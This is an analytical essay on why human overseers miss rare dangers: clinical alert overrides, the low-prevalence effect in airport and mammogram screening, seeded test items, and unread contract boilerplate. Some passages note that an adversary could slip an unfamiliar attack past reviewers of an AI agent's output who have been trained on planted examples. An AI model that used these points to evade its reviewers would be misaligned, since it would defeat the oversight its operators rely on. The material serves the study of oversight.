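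Many overrides are correct. Eye drops often contain the same compounds as blood-pressure pills, so they set off the same alerts, but an eye surgeon told EyeWorld that most drops have no large effect on the rest of the body. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* also found that most of the alerts it examined were right about the drugs but many were irrelevant to the patient. In Alabama, only 9.7% of the allergy alerts involved the exact drug listed in the patient's allergy record, while the rest involved related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert.

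Across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers who checked patients' charts judged 63% to 100% of overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, compared with 0% to 95% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts. Doctors commonly explained their overrides by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

One of those studies, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The sample was unusual because the researchers chose the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, in practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts.

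A high override rate is therefore as ambiguous as the high approval rate for permission prompts. Hospital records lack the known right answers that Anthropic's tester study had, but they can be used for a weaker test, checking whether doctors override alerts less often when the danger is greater.

In Alabama, override rates barely varied with the severity of the possible reaction or the patient's recorded history with the drug. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. The rate was 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of it. Someone weighing each alert would surely treat a first exposure differently from a tenth, so many of these overrides were probably reflexive.

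The reasons doctors enter aren't conclusive either. Physicians at the Alabama hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they anticipate these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. A doctor quoted in EyeWorld always enters "Benefit outweighs risk."

Doctors can respond selectively when alerts are rare and specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts over five years about common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Each alert concerned a patient whose genetic test showed that they break these drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode only 37% of the alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% (calculated by subtraction) when the patient had not. The override rate was also lower for patients with the riskier genetic result (30% against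 39%), and it did not trend upward over the five years. This was a different alert on a different subject, so it can't prove that rarity made the difference, but it shows that doctors don't dismiss every alert.

Few studies connect alert fatigue to injuries. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for harm from inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase. Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in the risk of harm. PSNet's *Automated identification of antibiotic overdoses and adverse drug events* (2018) summarises a study of the kind of error that occurred in San Francisco. Investigators reviewed all antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts and found that many overdoses had reached patients and caused symptoms.

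### Removing and repairing alerts

Wachter proposes reviewing alerts one at a time and removing any that people always click out of. By that standard, the Alabama hospital would have to remove nearly all its allergy alerts, including those for life-threatening reactions. If staff override alerts by reflex, a hospital can't use their overrides to identify which alerts are useless.

Masud and colleagues use the patient's history instead. In 52% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug after someone recorded the allergy, which suggests that they could tolerate it. Counting earlier doses raises the figure to 70%. The researchers estimate that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts. But suppressing 70% would still leave about 30,000 a year, and prescribers were overriding 98.8% of those too. The benefit depends on whether prescribers start reading alerts again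 once there are fewer of them, which the study did not test.

Ye and Bronstein cite a medical centre that reduced its alert volume by 75%. That would save a lot of time, but the figure doesn't measure how many errors were caught. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026) report in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* that the evidence for software that learns which alerts to suppress comes from single hospitals.

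A few broken alerts can produce much of the alert volume. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 different alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

The largest source was a reminder to verify a patient's existing medicines. Staff took no action 299,523 of the 303,166 times it appeared in six months. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the form before the pharmacist had finished with it. Nurses also received an alert to arrange a suicide assessment, which staff ignored 98% of the time. A diagnosis such as depression on the patient's list of problems could trigger it, even if the patient had come in for something else.

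Repairing these alerts is the easiest remedy to defend because it would remove many interruptions without losing anything useful. It wouldn't solve the whole problem, because staff also overrode about 75% of the remaining alerts. Some alerts also persist for legal reasons, whether or not anyone reads them. Several of the worst at Mayo existed to satisfy regulations, and PSNet notes that software developers hesitate to remove warnings because a harmed patient might sue.

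### Reminders, warnings and forced stops

Hospitals can also sort alerts by severity and make the serious ones harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a system with three alert levels at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. A reminder only notifies the doctor. A warning requires the doctor to change the prescription or write a reason for keeping it. A mandatory alert blocks the prescription until the doctor changes it. The system flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024.

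| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |

The hospital did not assign prescriptions to these levels at random, so the table can't show what would happen if the hospital turned every reminder into a warning. Different problems lead to different alerts, and doctors accept some corrections much more readily than others. The system stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but under 2% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis.

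Alerts for a single nasal spray also account for much of the success. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists corrected the spray's dosing rule for children aged 3 to 11. The system had been flagging two to four wrong doses of the spray a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year these flags led to 15,113 stopped prescriptions, more than a third of the total. Most of the flags must have been warnings, since the other two alert levels combined stopped only 3,838 prescriptions. If all of them were warnings, the system stopped about 43% of the prescriptions that drew other warnings. A manager could not have spotted the problem from the hospital's earlier records, because a faulty rule and a rare error both produce very few alerts.

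The written reasons at the warning level were a weak check. Doctors gave a reason for 25,844 prescriptions, and 97% of those went ahead. Pharmacists who were online were supposed to review the reasons, but only 1,384 prescriptions reached one. If the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the system counted that as approval. This happened 295 times, and 221 of those prescriptions went out. Doctors could also reject a pharmacist's objection by writing another reason. They did so 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead.

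A mandatory alert blocks the order whether or not anyone reads it, so the 96.9% figure doesn't show that doctors paid more attention to these alerts, found them clearer or took them more seriously. Blocking helps safety because protection no longer depends on a tired person noticing a message. But the block also holds when the rule is wrong for the patient, and a doctor who knows better can't simply go ahead with the order.

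*Safer Prescribing Still Elusive*, from The People's Pharmacy, describes a trial with nearly 2,000 prescribers that tested an alert for a dangerous drug combination. The alert made doctors stop and consult a pharmacist before combining the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic in Septra, which can cause serious bleeding. Some patients then waited up to three days for crucial medication because the interruption had distracted the prescriber.

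Forced stops therefore suit orders that are almost never right. Prescribing warfarin with Septra is dangerous but sometimes justified, whereas 38 times the normal dose of Septra is a mistake in practically any patient. A fixed upper limit would have blocked the San Francisco order even though both people clicked past the warning. But a limit set at five times the normal dose would not have stopped an order for three times the normal dose.

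## Rare threats in airport and medical screening

A fixed limit can stop only harms that someone has defined in advance, such as an impossible dose. No such rule describes every weapon in a suitcase or every early tumour, so a person has to look at each image, and nearly all the images show neither. Unlike people who click past a warning unread, airport screeners and radiologists do look, but they still miss a surprising share of the weapons and tumours.

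In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures resembling X-rayed luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). This rise in misses is called the *low-prevalence effect*. False alarms fell at the same time (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*).

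The volunteers could study each picture for as long as they liked. Unlike the decline on Mackworth's clock, the low-prevalence effect can occur even when the signal stays visible and the observer is rested.

### How searchers change when targets are rare

Wolfe and Van Wert explained the effect with two thresholds, one for giving up on a picture and one for deciding that an object is a target. When targets are rare, people give up sooner and demand more evidence before calling an object a target.

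Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) support both parts of this explanation. When targets were rare, searchers looked at fewer objects per image, took longer to look at the target, and were less likely to recognise it after looking straight at it.

Wolfe and Van Wert also did the reverse and put a target in 98% of simulated bags. According to their abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), false alarms rose, but people did not give the very frequent "yes" answers any faster. Rushing to give the usual answer therefore does not fully explain the errors.

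Fleck and Mitroff proposed a simpler cause, that searchers notice the target but have already pressed the usual key. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect disappeared. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that neither they nor another team could reproduce this result, and Mitroff later co-wrote a paper that found the effect.

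Becoming stricter makes sense if all mistakes cost the same. For the reviewer in the earlier signal-detection example, whose sensitivity was 2, the cheapest cut-off is:

cut-off = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / (k × p))

Here p is the share of items that are harmful, and k is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad and half the items are harmful, the best cut-off is 1, and the reviewer misses 16% of the harmful items. When 1% are harmful, the best cut-off rises to 3.3, and the reviewer misses 90%. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off at 1% is still 1, and a reviewer who raises it is making a mistake.

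### Radiologists and airport officers

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 breast-imaging specialists who had agreed to take part. Over nine months, this raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an added case. Six of the 14 later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

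The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were detectable.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed real patients depended on them. But a false alarm in the laboratory would not send a healthy woman for more tests, so readers there may have felt freer to raise one. They flagged 27% of healthy cases, against 20% in the clinic, though chance could explain that gap. Prevalence is the most likely cause of the extra misses, but the study's design can't isolate its effect.

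Wolfe reports similar effects in specialists reading cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport officers. Screeners at real checkpoints often spend only about six seconds on an image. But Donnelly and colleagues point out that screeners also look for liquids and other prohibited items, so they find something more often than participants in many laboratory experiments do.

Finding many common items may not help people find the rarest ones. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff, one of the researchers, says players seem to adjust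 to how often each item appears. An adversary could exploit this by choosing an unfamiliar kind of threat, even in a stream where the overseer regularly catches familiar ones.

### Criterion, sensitivity and feedback

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in 1% to 30% of images with one where they appeared in about half. When targets were rare, participants' criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, measured against the spread between participants. Their sensitivity to targets differed by only 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The size of the criterion shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

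The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, though an effect this large is unlikely to shrink to zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, as publication bias would produce, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. Some of the apparent shift toward a stricter criterion may also reflect shorter searches, because searchers who stop early answer "nothing there" more often.

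Telling people after every image whether they were right made the shift larger, by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare targets are. Caruso and colleagues suggest that without feedback, people who keep answering "no" may begin to doubt that they are detecting everything. In experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only when people received feedback. Summaries after each block of images made no reliable difference, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

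Laboratory experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect in workplaces where people rarely learn what they missed. A radiologist might not hear about a missed cancer for a year or more. Someone approving an AI agent's commands may be closer to the laboratory case, because after almost every approval they see the work continue and nothing go wrong.

False feedback can make people report more cancers. Kunar and colleagues had people without medical training search 500 mammograms, of which 4% showed a cancer. They told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. That group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but it raised more false alarms and was no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In another experiment, they gave false feedback about both misses and false alarms, and false alarms rose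 but misses did not fall.

Motivating searchers honestly had mixed results. Stressing the medical importance of the search reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people search for letters but not for cancers.

### Why a cleaner stream is harder to check

A person will miss a larger share of harmful items when those items are rarer, even with the same skill and intention to be careful. This affects any overseer who sees almost only harmless items, and an automated filter placed ahead of the overseer makes the problem worse.

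Suppose 2,000 items arrive, half of them harmful, and a filter removes 99% of the harmful ones. The overseer then sees 10 harmful items among 1,010. If the miss rates from the 2005 experiment applied, the overseer alone would miss 70 harmful items, and the filter and overseer together would miss 3. But an engineer who multiplied the filter's 1% miss rate by the overseer's original 7% would predict 0.7 missed items, less than a quarter of that number.

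Tests of reviewers can mislead in the same way if targets are more common in the test than at work. A hospital that tested its radiologists on images, half of which showed cancer, might record a detection rate of 88%, as in the laboratory session, even though they detect only 70% of cancers at work. Such a test can still help identify the better searchers. Among 141 students, Peltier and Becker found a correlation of 0.67 between accuracy with common targets and accuracy with rare ones.

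Prevalence may also explain part of the gap between Yan's participants, who saw bad requests often, and Anthropic's testers, who each saw only one and rarely refused it. But the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show how much prevalence mattered, and studies of searches for tools and tumours can't show how large its effect is when people review commands.

### Planting known threats

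*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many remedies that failed. Making people wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them half the display at a time. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that using an eye tracker to show people where they had not yet looked didn't help either.

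The effect did disappear when researchers asked people to pick the object most like the target instead of deciding whether a target was there. At an airport, this method would flag something in every bag. When another team added a second step, in which people decided whether the object they had chosen was a target, the effect returned.

Planting targets has worked better. A *seeded test item* is a known target that someone places in the work stream to measure or sustain attention. Many countries require airports to use a version called Threat Image Projection. The system inserts a fictitious gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

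Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of working screeners in which projected threats appeared in 4% of images, far more often than real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the projected threats improve detection of real ones.

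In a 2007 experiment described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), Wolfe and colleagues concentrated the planted targets in short bursts. People searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and only 2% of the bags held a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 extra bags and gave feedback during the bursts. Half of these extra bags held a target.

The miss rate for rare targets was then no higher than for common ones. But people also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Improving the search for 20 rare targets also took 200 planted targets and 40% more bags. Other experiments suggest that the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

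The results with professionals were more encouraging. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a test in which airport officers searched five sets of bags, with many banned objects in the fourth set and few in the others. The officers detected more in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe note that sensitivity also improved, both in this study and in a similar one with cervical cancer specialists, so the officers and specialists had not merely become readier to say "yes".

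Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among altered Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. For some students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each one. This improved detection of the real Ts about as much as a single burst did for the other students, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

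The next experiment showed a serious limitation of planting targets. In it, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. When every planted target was a T, students got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the reverse happened when every planted target was an O.

Eye-tracking suggested why. In a version where 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, but people did not search more thoroughly. When no target was present, they looked at an average of between 16 and 17 of the 24 letters, with or without planting. Planting changed the order of their search, so that they looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most.

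Feedback was not essential. Planted targets that students could not distinguish from real ones also improved detection, probably by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because a planted target can't change a searcher's expectations if the searcher never notices it.

An organisation that keeps planting the same attack in an AI agent's output may therefore teach its reviewers to find only that attack. An adversary who learned which attack it plants could use one that looks different. Planting a variety of attacks might help, because in the 2007 work people found a rare tool more often when a different tool appeared frequently. However, showing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. The T and the O also had no features in common by design, and real threats may overlap more.

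### Catch trials and double reading

Checking planted items takes time that an organisation could use to have a second person check everything. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe compared this double reading with a method that took the same effort from the initial readers. One person read each image and used the time saved to read *catch trials*, extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The readers, mostly undergraduates, knew about the catch trials, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

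When the targets were letters that stood out fairly well, people given catch trials seemed to detect more of them, but the evidence that their sensitivity improved was weak. With simulated tumours, detection probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20% and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial.

The false alarms would be a problem in real screening, where Wolfe puts the number of cancers at three or four per 1,000 women. If the false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 20%, about 130 more healthy women in every 1,000 would face further tests, while the catch trials could help find at most those three or four cancers.

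The comparison was small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment. Chen and Howe see no reason to expect trained radiologists to benefit more than students did. However, the airport officers and cervical cancer specialists detected more targets after bursts, which is some reason to think radiologists might benefit more.

The evidence for double reading is also disputed. Two readers who each miss 30% of targets will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss the same targets. Chen and Howe cite the 2007 work as showing that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues cite the same work and a later experiment as evidence that double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues count the later experiment in favour of double reading and the 2007 work against it.

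Because both readers see the same stream, the rarity of targets can make both of them require more evidence before flagging an item. A second reader who checks only the items the first has flagged will see a much higher proportion of harmful ones, but cannot catch any that the first reader let through.

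## Standard clauses in contracts

In double reading, a radiologist knows that a colleague will look at the same image. Most people who accept a standard contract haven't read it at all, and they trust that somebody else would have objected to anything outrageous. That somebody is another customer in the case of a software licence, and a bank or a lawyer in the case of a government bond.

### Software licences and the informed minority

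Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those who opened it read only a small part.

*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes how the software company PC Pitstop put an offer of money in its licence for users who read that section and got in touch. The offer worked as a seeded test item, and nobody claimed the $1,000 prize for four months.

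Scholars on both sides of the debate about regulating such contracts accept that most customers don't read them. Those who oppose regulation rely on the *informed minority* argument, which Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out in 1979. If enough careful customers refuse to buy on bad terms, and the seller can't tell them apart from the rest, the seller does best by offering good terms to everyone, including people who never read the contract.

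The argument depends on how many readers are enough to make an unfair clause unprofitable. In Schwartz and Wilde's numerical example, a third of customers were informed, according to an earlier version of the licence study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009). Suppose a seller makes $20 on each copy, and every reader walks away if the licence contains a certain unfair clause. If a third of customers read the licence, the clause is worth including only if it saves the seller more than $10 on each remaining copy. If two in 1,000 read it, a saving of about 4 cents per copy is enough.

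Bakos and colleagues made a similar comparison for a real term, the promise of maintenance and support. They estimated that a seller would do better to lose every customer who reads the contract than to offer that promise, and that this would probably still be true if such customers were 10 to 100 times as common.

The few people who read the terms may not exert even that much pressure. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who read it were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the terms were.

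Software licences may still be fair, since a seller may avoid bad terms to protect its reputation. Shoppers were also somewhat sensible about which licences they skipped, as they were more likely to open those of small companies and of products that might arouse suspicion, such as free software. But a customer who skips a licence on the assumption that other customers have checked it is almost certainly wrong.

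### The equal-ranking clause and Argentina

A sovereign bond is a tradable loan to a government, and billions of dollars can be at stake. An underwriter, usually an investment bank, sells the bond to investors. The government and the underwriter both hire expensive lawyers to settle the contract, but the investors have no lawyer of their own in the negotiation.

Nearly every government bond contract contains a *pari passu* clause, which promises that the bond ranks equally with the government's other debts. When a company goes bankrupt, equal ranking determines how its creditors share what is left. Nobody can liquidate a country, so it was unclear what the clause did in a government's contract. Lawyers considered it harmless and left it in, according to *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024).

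Credit Slips' *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause* quotes Argentina's promise that its payment obligations on the bonds "shall at all times rank at least equally" with its other foreign debt. When Argentina later asked its creditors to accept less than it owed them, some refused. These holdouts argued that equal ranking meant equal payment, so Argentina could not pay the creditors who had accepted the offer without also paying the holdouts. New York courts agreed in a series of decisions that made the clause famous in 2011.

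Suppose a government owes $100 billion, and the holders of $90 billion agree to take 30 cents on the dollar. Under the courts' interpretation, the holders of the other $10 billion can block those payments until they are paid in full. Creditors who foresee this have little reason to accept 30 cents. Credit Slips points out that the clause, read broadly, becomes a promise never to restructure. Argentina eventually settled with the holdouts for billions of dollars.

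In a sample of bonds from the 2000s, nearly half had language that worked the same way as Argentina's. New contracts could have corrected the clause, but Choi et al. (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, found no meaningful revisions until late 2014. By then governments had issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected clause. Gulati and Scott (2013), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, report that more than 90% of the contracts issued after the new interpretation appeared contained no attempt to clarify the clause.

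The *Financial Times* alone published almost 100 items on the dispute, so inattention can't explain this delay. Gulati and Scott blame the economics of large law firms, which need to process many deals quickly. One partner told them that his firm's software let a junior lawyer produce a contract in three and a half minutes. Lawyers also feared that investors would pay less for a bond whose wording differed from everyone else's. *Pari Passu Clauses as Skeuomorphs* (Baird, 2017) finds the delay harder to excuse, since the usual defences of bad boilerplate don't fit a trillion-dollar market of professionals.

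When Mexico added a sentence to the clause in 2015 to rule out the interpretation that had hurt Argentina, its lawyers also dropped the cross-reference that defined which debts the clause covered. Scott and colleagues found the same two law firms on all six Mexican contracts they examined between 1995 and 2020, so a change of lawyers doesn't explain the mistake. They suggest that lawyers who revise a clause to fix one problem are more likely to introduce another.

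### Seventeen kinds of aberrant wording

Scott and colleagues tested whether the equal-ranking clause was an isolated case. They followed debt negotiations for a decade and collected 17 kinds of wording that at least one side had used to demand better terms. They searched for these in 100 randomly chosen bonds from 2020–22. Every contract contained at least one, and the average was nine. The true number of problems is probably higher, because the 31 senior lawyers they interviewed named enough further examples to bring the list above 40.

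The researchers attribute eight of the 17 to lawyers who deliberately changed the standard text to favour the government. They attribute six to mistakes, half of which arose when lawyers introduced new clauses. The last three, including the equal-ranking clause, are leftovers that lawyers copied from company bonds and older loans in the early 1990s.

One deliberate change concerns who may correct the contract. Usually a trustee, who represents the investors, has to agree that a correction is minor or harmless. Zambia's 2012 bond let the government, as issuer, make any change that was harmless "in the sole opinion of the Issuer". Taken literally, this would let Zambia cut the interest rate and call the cut harmless.

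Another deliberate change affects the government's promise not to claim immunity from lawsuits. In the usual version, the promise holds as far as the law allows in the country where the creditor sues. Some contracts refer instead to "applicable law", which might include a law the government passes later to take the promise back.

The mistakes in these government bond contracts help neither the government nor most investors. For example, some contracts let bondholders demand immediate repayment if the government defaults on almost any debt, which could include a local firefighter's disputed salary. Such a clause would benefit only an activist creditor who later wants to disrupt a settlement, and that creditor had no part in writing the contract.

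To see how the wording had spread, Scott and colleagues compared the recent bonds with 75 from 1990–95:

| Wording | Who gains | Share of bonds, 1990–95 | Share of bonds, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government alone decides which corrections are harmless | Government | 20% | 67% |
| The government keeps immunity for assets it needs for public functions | Government | 28% | 55% |
| Local law decides whether officials properly authorised the bond | Government | 8% | 34% |
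| A default on almost any government debt counts as a default on the bond | Activist creditors | 26% | 11% |
| A promise about collateral covers almost all the government's debts | Activist creditors | 31% | 3% |

Seven of the eight changes that favour governments became more common, while the recurring mistakes that hurt governments became rarer. This is what would happen if the governments' lawyers read the contracts carefully and nobody read them as carefully for the investors.

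However, the researchers mostly infer intention from who benefits, and they acknowledge that the deliberate group may include accidents that government lawyers noticed and left alone. One interviewee described this happening and doubted that anyone would insert such language on purpose. Another recalled that a country's attorney general was unsure whether New York law could decide if officials had properly authorised the loan, so the two sides openly agreed to leave that question to local law. The interviewees rejected the suggestion that lawyers insert phrases secretly, though they would have an obvious reason to deny it.

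A lawyer who knowingly leaves in a clause that is useful by accident is still exploiting the other side's inattention, even though the lawyer didn't plant it. Investors who never read the clause are equally exposed whether it was planted or accidental.

Ukraine's contracts provide the best-dated example of a rewording that looks intentional. In four contracts from 2002 to 2014, the trustee had to judge that a change would not harm investors. Russia's 2014 invasion made a future default more likely, and the 2018 contract gave that judgement to Ukraine alone. Ukraine had also changed its underwriter, and the new underwriter had a different law firm, but neither had a reason to want a clause that favoured Ukraine. The contracts don't show who proposed the new wording or whether the banks noticed it.

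Poorer countries, which are more likely to need such leverage, averaged 3.0 of the eight pro-government wordings, compared with 1.6 for richer ones. These averages are inconsistent with the study's clause-by-clause figures, which add up to about 3.5 per bond, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But governments that used one of the busiest law firms had no more of these wordings than others did, which fits poorly with a theory that credits the wordings to experts. Scott and colleagues reply that most of the wording probably entered in earlier deals and then stayed.

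### Where the changes sit

The standard contract has 16 sections, and the 17 kinds of wording appear in nine of them. In each of six sections, more than 80% of the recent bonds contained at least one of the 17 kinds. These six include the sections on defaults and on how the parties can modify the contract, which are not obscure. Scott and colleagues argue that simple inattention would be a more plausible explanation if the wording were concentrated in a single neglected section.

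That argument assumes that readers study some legal sections and neglect others. In *Contracts of Inattention*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Marcel Kahan and Mitu Gulati describe a different pattern, based on interviews with more than 40 lawyers and investors about riskier company bonds. Large investors look carefully at the pricing terms but generally don't read the rest of the contract, which can run to 100 pages, or pay a lawyer to read it. They mostly want to know that it broadly follows the standard form. If buyers of government bonds behave similarly, inattention would leave problems throughout the legal text.

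None of the 17 appear in the section on interest, which investors presumably check, but none appear in the dull sections on notices and agents either. The wording appears where it can affect who gets paid or who can sue, and an adversary would look for that effect as well as for a lack of readers. Placement within a section may also matter, since the correction clause usually comes at the end of the section on modifications. Scott and colleagues recorded where the wording was but not what anyone read, so the link between placement and readership remains loose.

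A footnote in their study gives more direct evidence that investors were unaware of the wording. One of the researchers had co-written articles in the *Financial Times* about such clauses in the bonds of countries in distress. In preliminary results, prices moved significantly after publication in every case. If investors had already known about the clauses, prices should not have moved.

### Two words removed from a default clause

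Company bonds contain similar traps. Private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, often want to take cash out of the companies they own. Bond contracts usually forbid this if "a Default or Event of Default shall have occurred". In several deals, the firms' lawyers shortened the wording to "an Event of Default shall have occurred".

The two terms sound alike but apply at different times. A missed interest payment is a default straight away. It becomes an event of default only if the company still hasn't paid when a 30-day grace period ends. Suppose a company owes interest on June 1, doesn't pay it, and has $50 million left in the bank:

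| Date | Status | May it pay its owners under the usual wording? | May it pay its owners under the changed wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 31 | No default | Yes | Yes |
| June 1 | Default | No | Yes |
| June 2–30 | Default, in the grace period | No | Yes |
| July 1 | Event of default | No | No |

Under the changed wording, the owners can move the $50 million out of the company in June, subject to any other limits in the contract. The ban takes effect in July, when the money may already be gone. The two versions have the same effect on every other date in the table, so an investor who checked only that the contract banned payments after default would miss the change.

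According to Kahan and Gulati, investors noticed the deletion and objected, but only after several deals had gone through. Adding a word can be just as harmful. CreditSights' *European High Yield 2025 Year in Review* describes how the word "Affiliates" widened a common exception in a contract for the French retailer Picard. The wider exception would let the company hand any of its protected subsidiaries to its shareholders, which defeats the purpose of limiting payments to shareholders.

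### How investors came to notice a change

Kahan and Gulati's main case began with a 2016 court ruling against the lender Cash America. Bond contracts commonly let a company buy back its bonds early by paying investors a premium. If the company defaults, investors can demand immediate repayment, but only at face value. A company that wanted to escape a promise in the contract might therefore prefer to break it and repay only face value. The court held that a company owed investors the premium as well if it broke such a promise voluntarily.

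Many leading lawyers thought the court had misread the contract. Within a few months, they added language to more than a dozen new bonds to rule out the court's interpretation. Lawyers for the companies and the banks agreed they were only restoring the original meaning, so they saw no need to alert the investors.

In early 2017 Covenant Review, a firm that analyses bond contracts for investors, warned about the new language. Investors then refused to buy bonds that contained it, and by March the lawyers had stopped trying to insert it. The lawyers had come close to removing a protection that investors thought they had, though they had not set out to deceive anyone.

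*Contracts of Inattention* (2021), the published version of this research, applies its title to contracts like these, in which the parties are sophisticated but have no lawyer of their own and give little attention to the fine print. Unlike software customers, they can force a change once they notice a problem.

One specialist reader, Covenant Review, was enough here because it told the other investors what it had found, and together they could refuse to buy. The few people who read software licences protected nobody, since a shopper who closes a licence page doesn't warn other shoppers. Even a tiny informed minority can therefore protect everyone else if it can alert them and they can act on the warning.

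The episode also shows that standard wording is not always hard to change. The lawyers who disliked the Cash America ruling rewrote their contracts within months, but lawyers took about three years to revise the equal-ranking clause after it became famous.

### Inattention and its rivals

Lack of time is one reason so few people read these contracts. BNN Bloomberg's *Private equity gets pushback on attempts to strip investor protections* (2025) reports that lenders often have only a few days to consider documents that are hundreds of pages long. Nearly all the lawyers interviewed for *Contractual Landmines* mentioned the pressure to sell a bond while market conditions were good. Time pressure explains why errors survive but not why anyone adds new words, since copying the last contract is quickest.

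Weak incentives can leave errors in place even when somebody reads the contract. Underwriters earn their fee when the deal closes and sell the bonds almost immediately. The officials who borrow the money may have left office before any default. The government often chooses and pays the underwriter's lawyers as well as its own. One expert told Scott and colleagues about pointing out a serious error to a young lawyer on the other side. The young lawyer was too frightened to change the standard form, and the expert let the matter drop, so the error remained.

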